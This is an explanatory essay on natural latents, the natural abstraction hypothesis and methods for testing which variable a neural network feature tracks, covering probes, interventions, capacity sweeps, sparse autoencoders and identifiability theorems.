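Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity.

The forecaster's two barometers fail this test. Each shows the right pressure nine times in ten, so every combination of readings can occur, and no varying quantity can be determined with certainty from each reading alone. The pressure mediates between the readings, but one reading leaves 0.469 bits of doubt about it. The theorem's limit is then 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless for a latent with only 1 bit of entropy.

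Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations. With nine barometers grouped at each of two stations, one station's readings leave only 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the pressure, so any latent that fully explains why the stations agree must determine the pressure to within 0.01 bits.

Neither condition involves an intervention, however. Suppose the second station's instruments copy the first station's majority reading, with the usual 10% of errors, instead of measuring the air pressure. The statistics and the natural latent would be almost the same, but changing the air pressure at the second station would no longer move its needles. Two agents could therefore translate each other's variable perfectly and still disagree about what would happen if someone set its value.

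### Agents that don't predict equally well

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Its error terms allow for imperfect latents but not for differences between these probabilities. Limited predictors usually don't meet this assumption, but the proof depends on it because Alice's latent is redundant under her probabilities, while Bob's mediates under his.

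Small disagreements are often harmless. Suppose the two agents' probabilities never differ by more than 1 percentage point for any event involving X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent has two values that she can read exactly from X₁. Under standard limits on how fast entropy can change, the disagreement then adds at most 0.08 bits to the uncertainty. If the latent has K values, the disagreement can add up to a further 0.01 × log₂(K − 1) bits.

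But an error that is small for each observation can be large for a group. If one agent thinks a coin is fair and the other gives heads 51%, they differ by 1 percentage point on a single flip. Over 2,000 flips, they assign some events probabilities that differ by about 35 percentage points. So although grouping observations makes latents more redundant, it also makes agreement harder to achieve. Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems aren't always robust to approximate agreement. He thinks a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction that considers all possible programs, avoids the problem.

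The guarantee fails when Bob has dropped the latent. He might, for example, predict each weather station well but treat the two as independent. The stations then share no information in his model, so a constant latent mediates between them with zero error. Measured against the real weather, that latent leaves 0.99 bits of shared information unexplained, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Mediation therefore has to be checked against real observations, because an investigator who checked it only within Bob's model would wrongly conclude that the guarantee applied.

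Other variables can still be translated despite this loss. The agents need to agree only about the two observables in question. If Bob has dropped the pressure but predicts two thermometers correctly, his latents can still determine the temperature.

### What a smaller predictor keeps of a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of mind will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel has a reason to represent it. They present this as an intuition, and it is a good one for a predictor with just enough capacity to store the latent. If the latent is exact, the observations X₁ and X₂ share H(latent) bits, so each bit used to encode it yields one bit of prediction, which is the most any code can achieve.

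When predictors can't store the whole natural latent, different codes can be equally predictive. Suppose the latent has four equally likely levels and two predictors can each store 1 bit. One merges level 1 with 2 and level 3 with 4. The other merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both keep 1 bit of predictive information, the most that either can, but their variables are independent of each other. A predictor that stores the whole latent can translate both variables, but the two small predictors can't translate each other's at all unless something else, such as unequal stakes, makes them merge the same levels.

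### Do concepts converge because of the world?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, the larger claim behind the theorem, is that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth argues for it from the physics of gases. Collisions between molecules are chaotic, so predictions about the distant future depend on ever finer digits of the starting positions, which no instrument records. Only quantities that the collisions conserve, such as energy, remain predictable, so even a superintelligence would have to rely on them.

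He adds that nearly all functions are this sensitive. If a function chosen at random turns a million bits into one, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. Quantities that can be predicted from incomplete data are therefore rare, and different minds should notice the same ones.

A commenter on the post pointed out that conservation isn't enough. If each step flips an even number of bits in a long random string, the string's parity (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s) never changes. But someone who has seen all the bits except one knows nothing about the parity, so it isn't redundant across the bits. The parity doesn't mediate between the bits either, because anyone who knows it can work out the last bit from the others.

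Parity meets both conditions if the two observables are the *whole* string now and the whole string much later. So whether a variable is natural depends on how one divides the world into observables. An observer whose instrument misses a single bit can't use the division that makes parity natural. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on a division.

Critics of the hypothesis argue from this kind of dependence. Today's networks have similar architectures and learn from photographs, text and measurements that people chose to make, at scales that matter to people and with instruments designed around human theories. If such networks develop similar features, their shared data and similar ways of learning could explain it, whether or not the features match divisions in nature. Even temperature depends on a choice of which large-scale properties to track, and physicists use different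 variables at different scales. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, since all of it passes through human instruments.

The best reply is that once two agents share observables and divide them in the same way, whether a latent mediates and is redundant depends on the observations and not on either agent's architecture. This defends a narrower claim than the hypothesis, because it doesn't show that agents with different senses would settle on the same observables. Similar features in two networks trained on human photographs don't favor either side, because people on both sides would expect them.

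Wentworth's earlier theorems drew more technical criticism. One applied only to infinitely many variables and gave no approximation for finite collections, so it had no consequences for everyday concepts such as "window". Wentworth later agreed that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The 2025 theorem answers this objection because it needs only two observables and includes explicit error terms.

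Another objection still stands, which is that Wentworth's argument assumed that a small summary of each observation captures everything relevant to the rest of the world, when the hard part is explaining why such summaries exist. He accepted that this was a gap. The new theorem specifies what follows if a natural latent exists, but doesn't show that trees or windows have one. If we loosen the conditions until trees and windows satisfy them, many rival variables may satisfy them too, and a mind's choice among these could depend on its architecture, training and goals. In the coin example, ten intervals and eleven intervals satisfy the conditions about equally well, but neither set can be computed exactly from the other.

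Wentworth warns against applying the results directly to language models, and thinks anyone who tries is probably deeply confused about both. He and Lorell aim to develop a general theory of agency first.

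## How can one test which part of the world a feature tracks?

A test of a feature's label is useful if a wrong label would fail it. Suppose an investigator looks at the predictor that keeps only the sum of the two radiators' outputs and forecasts the kitchen's warming as half that sum, and labels this feature "output of the kitchen radiator".

| Test | Result if the label were right | Actual result |
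|---|---|---|
| Read the kitchen radiator's output from the feature on ordinary days | 100% of its variation | 90% |
| Use the same readout when someone sets the hall radiator at random | 100% | 50% |
| Give the feature the value it has when the hall output is 2 units lower and the kitchen output is the same | Forecast stays the same | Forecast falls by 1 degree |

The ordinary readout is the weakest of these tests, because any variable correlated with the right one can also score well on it. A test that breaks the correlation is stronger, and swapping the feature's value is stronger still, because it also shows whether the predictor uses the feature. Researchers can also retrain the predictor on new examples, with a different capacity, or for a different task. This takes the most work, but it can show which distinctions the predictor makes and why others are missing.

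### Ordinary probes

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that predicts a named variable from a network's internal state. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that a probe's score has no fixed meaning and proposes two reference points. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already achieves, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful figure is then

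(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effect differs between studies. On noisier data, the probe's score for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the gap recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the networks lost information.

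Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models. The letters in a place's name predict 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, but the published probes do clearly better. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 and 0.36, so borough names and numbers in the text could explain the published scores. Probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status are 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that uses only the text of the conversation reaches 92% to 98%.

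A probe's result also depends on which variable the investigator chooses. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less than the 80% Garg got by recording who placed each disc and ignoring flips. When the probe instead had to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, it was right 99% of the time, against a floor of 81%. The network did track flips, but it encoded whose disc was on each square relative to the player whose turn it was.

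Even with a floor, a blend of two variables can score well. The two radiators' outputs have a correlation of 0.8, so the hall output alone predicts 64% of the variation in the kitchen output, and the floor is 0.64. The sum of the two outputs predicts 90%, so it recovers (0.90 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 72% of the remaining gap, although it includes the hall output as well as the kitchen output.

Probes can also succeed when a network predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a controller the true simulator of a cart that swings up a pole, then added noise to the simulator's steps. The controller earned less reward, but probes could still read the state perfectly. They therefore also checked whether the internal state a network predicts for a later moment matches the one it computes from the observations at that moment. For TD-MPC2,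 a network that learned the task from images, the match after ten steps was only 30%. Supplying the true velocities raised it to 81%, though the reward hardly changed.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful only if it passes this check and also represents different states of the environment with different internal states. A compressed predictor fails the second condition whenever it merges states. It can still pass the check if the merged states lead to the same later values of the feature.

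### Breaking the usual correlation

Other researchers had trained probes to read from language models whether a statement is true. In data sets of statements comparing the sizes of numbers, Garg found that wording alone predicts truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high score there is little evidence that a probe tracks truth. But a wording-based classifier trained on these data sets did no better than chance (49%) on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%.

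This result rules out the wording of the number statements as an explanation, but not everything else that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people assert a statement. To separate truth from frequency of assertion, the test would have to include common misconceptions, which people often assert although they are false.

Breaking correlations can also distinguish a coarse version of one variable from a blend of several. Simoes and colleagues compare two codes by their variation of information, which is zero when the codes are equivalent:

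H(A|B) + H(B|A).

To test a label, it is more informative to look at the two terms separately. For the logbook that merged four pressure levels into "low" and "high", H(entry|pressure) is zero and H(pressure|entry) is 1 bit, so the entry is a coarse version of the pressure. A feature that still varies when the pressure is fixed contains noise or responds to something else.

An investigator has to check this on data where the other hidden variables vary independently of the pressure. The vary-one analysis of transformers made a similar comparison, but it required control over the process that generated the data.

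### Swapping a feature's value between inputs

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a feature in the way its label implies.

1. Run the network on two inputs and record the feature's value for the second.
2. Run the first input again, but replace the feature's value with the recorded one.
3. Compare the output with what should happen if only the named variable had changed.

Suppose both radiators have an output of 1 in the first input and 0 in the second. The swap lowers the kitchen forecast from 1 degree to 0, as it would if the label "kitchen radiator" were correct. The wrong label passes this test because both outputs changed together. If the second input instead has a kitchen output of 1 and a hall output of −1, the forecast again falls to 0, even though the kitchen radiator's output is the same in both inputs. Whether a swap reveals a wrong label therefore depends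 on which pair of inputs the investigator chooses.

Compression makes a failed swap harder to interpret. A swap may change nothing because the feature merges the two values or because the network doesn't use the feature, so an investigator has to include pairs of values that the feature distinguishes. If features overlap, a swap can also alter other features, so an unexpected change in the output doesn't by itself show that the label is wrong.

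The effect of removing a feature may also appear in predictions for later tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, removed features one at a time from Gemma 2, a language model. For each feature, they divided the change in predictions for later tokens by the change for the very next token. Features related to code and other formal structure were more likely to have an extremely high or low ratio. Checking only the next token would underestimate the effect of features with high ratios.

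*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that several studies of Othello networks found causal connections between linear board probes and the network's function, while another study described the network's model of the board as fragmented. Both can be true, because a network could compute its estimates of the squares with many separate local rules and still use those estimates correctly.

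Even a perfect set of swaps shows only how the feature works inside the network, not what effects the tracked variable has in the world.

### Teaching the network something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the inductive-bias probe, a test of which situations a network treats as alike when it learns from a few examples. The test doesn't require finding a feature. For a variable with a finite number of states, it works as follows.

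1. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the network on 100 examples with these labels, and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples and labels.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

Two inputs in the same state should get the same prediction, and two inputs in different states should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues score these requirements separately, from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every input the same prediction would score 1 on the first.

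In one of their environments, a walker on a line of positions can move left, move right or stay. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but a transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Chang says the network's bias is "pretty good" with two or three positions but diverges from the true state as more are added.

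A transformer trained on Othello ranked a legal move first more than 99% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer not trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures. Training therefore made the network worse at telling boards apart and no better at recognising the same board.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks group Othello boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. The other four network designs showed the same pattern, both in Othello and on the line of positions.

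This grouping is coarser than the predictive states. The second and third positions on the line allow the same moves now, but different moves after a step to the left. A lossless predictor of the whole future therefore has to distinguish them, while a predictor of only the next move doesn't.

The networks still held some information about the rest of the board. After further training to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Rofin and colleagues also found that linear probes could recover the state of squares that don't affect the next legal moves, but less accurately than that of squares that do.

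They explain this by tracing which parts of the training signal strengthen each feature. Learning to predict the next move directly strengthened the features of squares that affect that move, but had no clear direct effect on the features of other squares. Those other features are still strengthened indirectly, in two ways. Later predictions can use earlier internal states, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at one point in the game also runs where it isn't needed. In Othello, then, the network still represents distinctions that matter less for the next move, but more weakly.

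In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and searched for the formula that best fitted the forces it predicted. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a simple model with access to the true state.

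A poor score on this kind of test may mean that the variable is missing from the network, or that it is present in a form that a few examples don't teach the network to use. The test also can't identify which feature is responsible, so it can supplement swaps but not replace them.

### Changing the capacity or the task

With an optimal code, the radiator predictor keeps only the sum of the two radiators' outputs until its capacity exceeds 1.58 bits, and then begins to track the difference as well. Retraining it with more capacity would therefore show that the first feature was a blend of the two outputs. If the feature had been a coarse version of one radiator's output, more capacity could have made it finer without adding a second variable.

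In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) ran a sweep of this kind in reply to the planet experiment. They argue that the original transformer had a poor map of space because it divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. A linear probe of the token vectors recovered only 86% of the variation in position. They gave new transformers continuous coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the transformers could use.

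| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory leads networks to Newton's account of the planets, based on forces, while a long memory leads them to Kepler's, based on ellipses. The networks with longer memories also predicted better. More memory therefore moved the most readable feature away from the force that causes the planet's acceleration.

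However, their evidence comes only from linear probes, and the floors are probably high. The sun's pull follows the same formula in all their simulations, so the planet's current position determines the force. Two recent positions also nearly determine the whole ellipse. Both the force and the ellipse can therefore be computed in both conditions, so the scores show only which is easier to read with a linear probe.

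Swapping in a different force value would be more convincing. The positions are 0.2 time units apart, so increasing the force by one unit should shift the next predicted position by about 0.2² = 0.04 units. One could also give the simulated planet a sudden push. A network that uses forces should predict accurately again once it has two positions from after the push, whereas one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would probably mix the old orbit with the new one.

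Researchers can also vary the task. Rofin and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, and in some of them prevented later predictions from influencing what the network computed for earlier words. These models predicted much worse than the normal ones, with a loss of 3.29 compared with 2.53, but probes read simple grammatical features about equally well in both. The main exception was a feature for a word's position in the story, which depended partly on its usefulness for later predictions. Probe scores from the normal models alone could not have shown this.

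Capacity sweeps compare different networks, so a change between them may be due to chance in training. A larger code also doesn't always include all the distinctions in a smaller one. An investigator should train several networks at each setting before concluding that a distinction appears or disappears because of capacity.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the latents?

The tests above start with a candidate variable, but a sparse autoencoder produces features, as directions, without one. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and total activity. Researchers can check whether the directions match hidden variables only when they already know those variables.

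Bereska and colleagues used such networks, but their correlation of 0.94 with the reference values is for the *number* of features. A sparse autoencoder could find the right number of features without finding the right features, for instance by replacing two latents with two different blends of them.

The penalty on activity can also make a sparse autoencoder merge two latents into one feature. Suppose a network stores two latents in directions at right angles, and they are always active together, each with the value 1. Describing them with two features takes a total activity of 2. A single feature halfway between the two directions takes only √2 ≈ 1.41 and reconstructs the network's activity equally well. The sparse autoencoder then learns the single feature, although the network stores the latents in separate directions.

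It is also possible to mistake one latent for several. A belief about three states varies in a plane, and features that can't be negative need at least three directions to cover that plane, so one latent can turn into three features. Directions from a sparse autoencoder are therefore candidates that need the same tests as any other feature.

### What identifiability theorems require

More than one set of latents may fit the data perfectly. Suppose latents a and b are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are too, so no amount of such data can show which pair generated it. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which only one set of latents fits, usually up to their order and scale. Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to learn causal variables from raw observations, rely on these theorems.

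The theorems need extra information, which can come from interventions, data from several environments, or sparse structure. If someone changes a alone, both mixed variables change, while b stays the same. If the variance of a is 4 in a second environment, a and b are still independent there, but the mixed variables have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If each sensor responds to only one latent, the correct description needs fewer links than the mixed one.

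These theorems typically also assume that different values of the latents produce different observations, and that the learned representation preserves those differences. A representation smaller than the set of latents breaks the second assumption. The theorem then no longer guarantees that each surviving feature matches a latent. (Some theorems promise to recover only a group of latents, such as those that two cameras both record, but the representation still needs room for the whole group.)

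Interventions in the training data don't fix this. Suppose someone sets the hall radiator at random on half of all days. The overall correlation between the outputs falls to 0.4, so their sum has a variance of 1.4 and their difference 0.6. The best linear code with a single number still stores the sum. If the limit is in bits, and we treat the outputs as Gaussian, the best code starts to store the difference once it has more than about 0.6 bits, down from 1.58. The same data would be very useful for testing the feature, because they would show that it is a blend.

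A large enough representation may not be sufficient in practice either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the cart's true state through scrambling layers that lost no information, and trained a network called LeWM on the result. LeWM could do the task with zero or one scrambling layers, but failed with two or three. The theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may not find.

### A procedure for one feature

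1. **State the label.** Write down the variable, how finely the feature is supposed to track it, and the most plausible rival variables. Work out in advance what each would imply for the tests below.
2. **Probe ordinary data.** Compare the score with what simple inputs achieve. A score no higher than this floor gives the label no support, though it doesn't refute it.
3. **Break the correlations.** Keep the readout fixed, hold the named variable constant and vary the rivals. If the feature follows a rival, the label is wrong or incomplete. Then vary the named variable alone. If the feature doesn't distinguish some of its values, replace the label with a coarser one.
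4. **Swap values.** Choose pairs of inputs for which the label and its rivals imply different outputs. If the outputs consistently follow a rival, the label is refuted. If no swap changes any output, including later ones, the network doesn't use the feature in these situations.
5. **Retrain.** Increase the capacity and change the task, with several runs for each setting. If the feature repeatedly splits into features for different latents, the original was probably a blend.
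6. **Act on the world.** If the label names a cause, set that variable in the environment or in a trusted simulator, leaving its usual companions alone. If the outcome doesn't change, the variable is not a cause of that outcome under those conditions, however well the feature tracks it. If the outcome depends on how the variable is set, the label is too coarse to act on.
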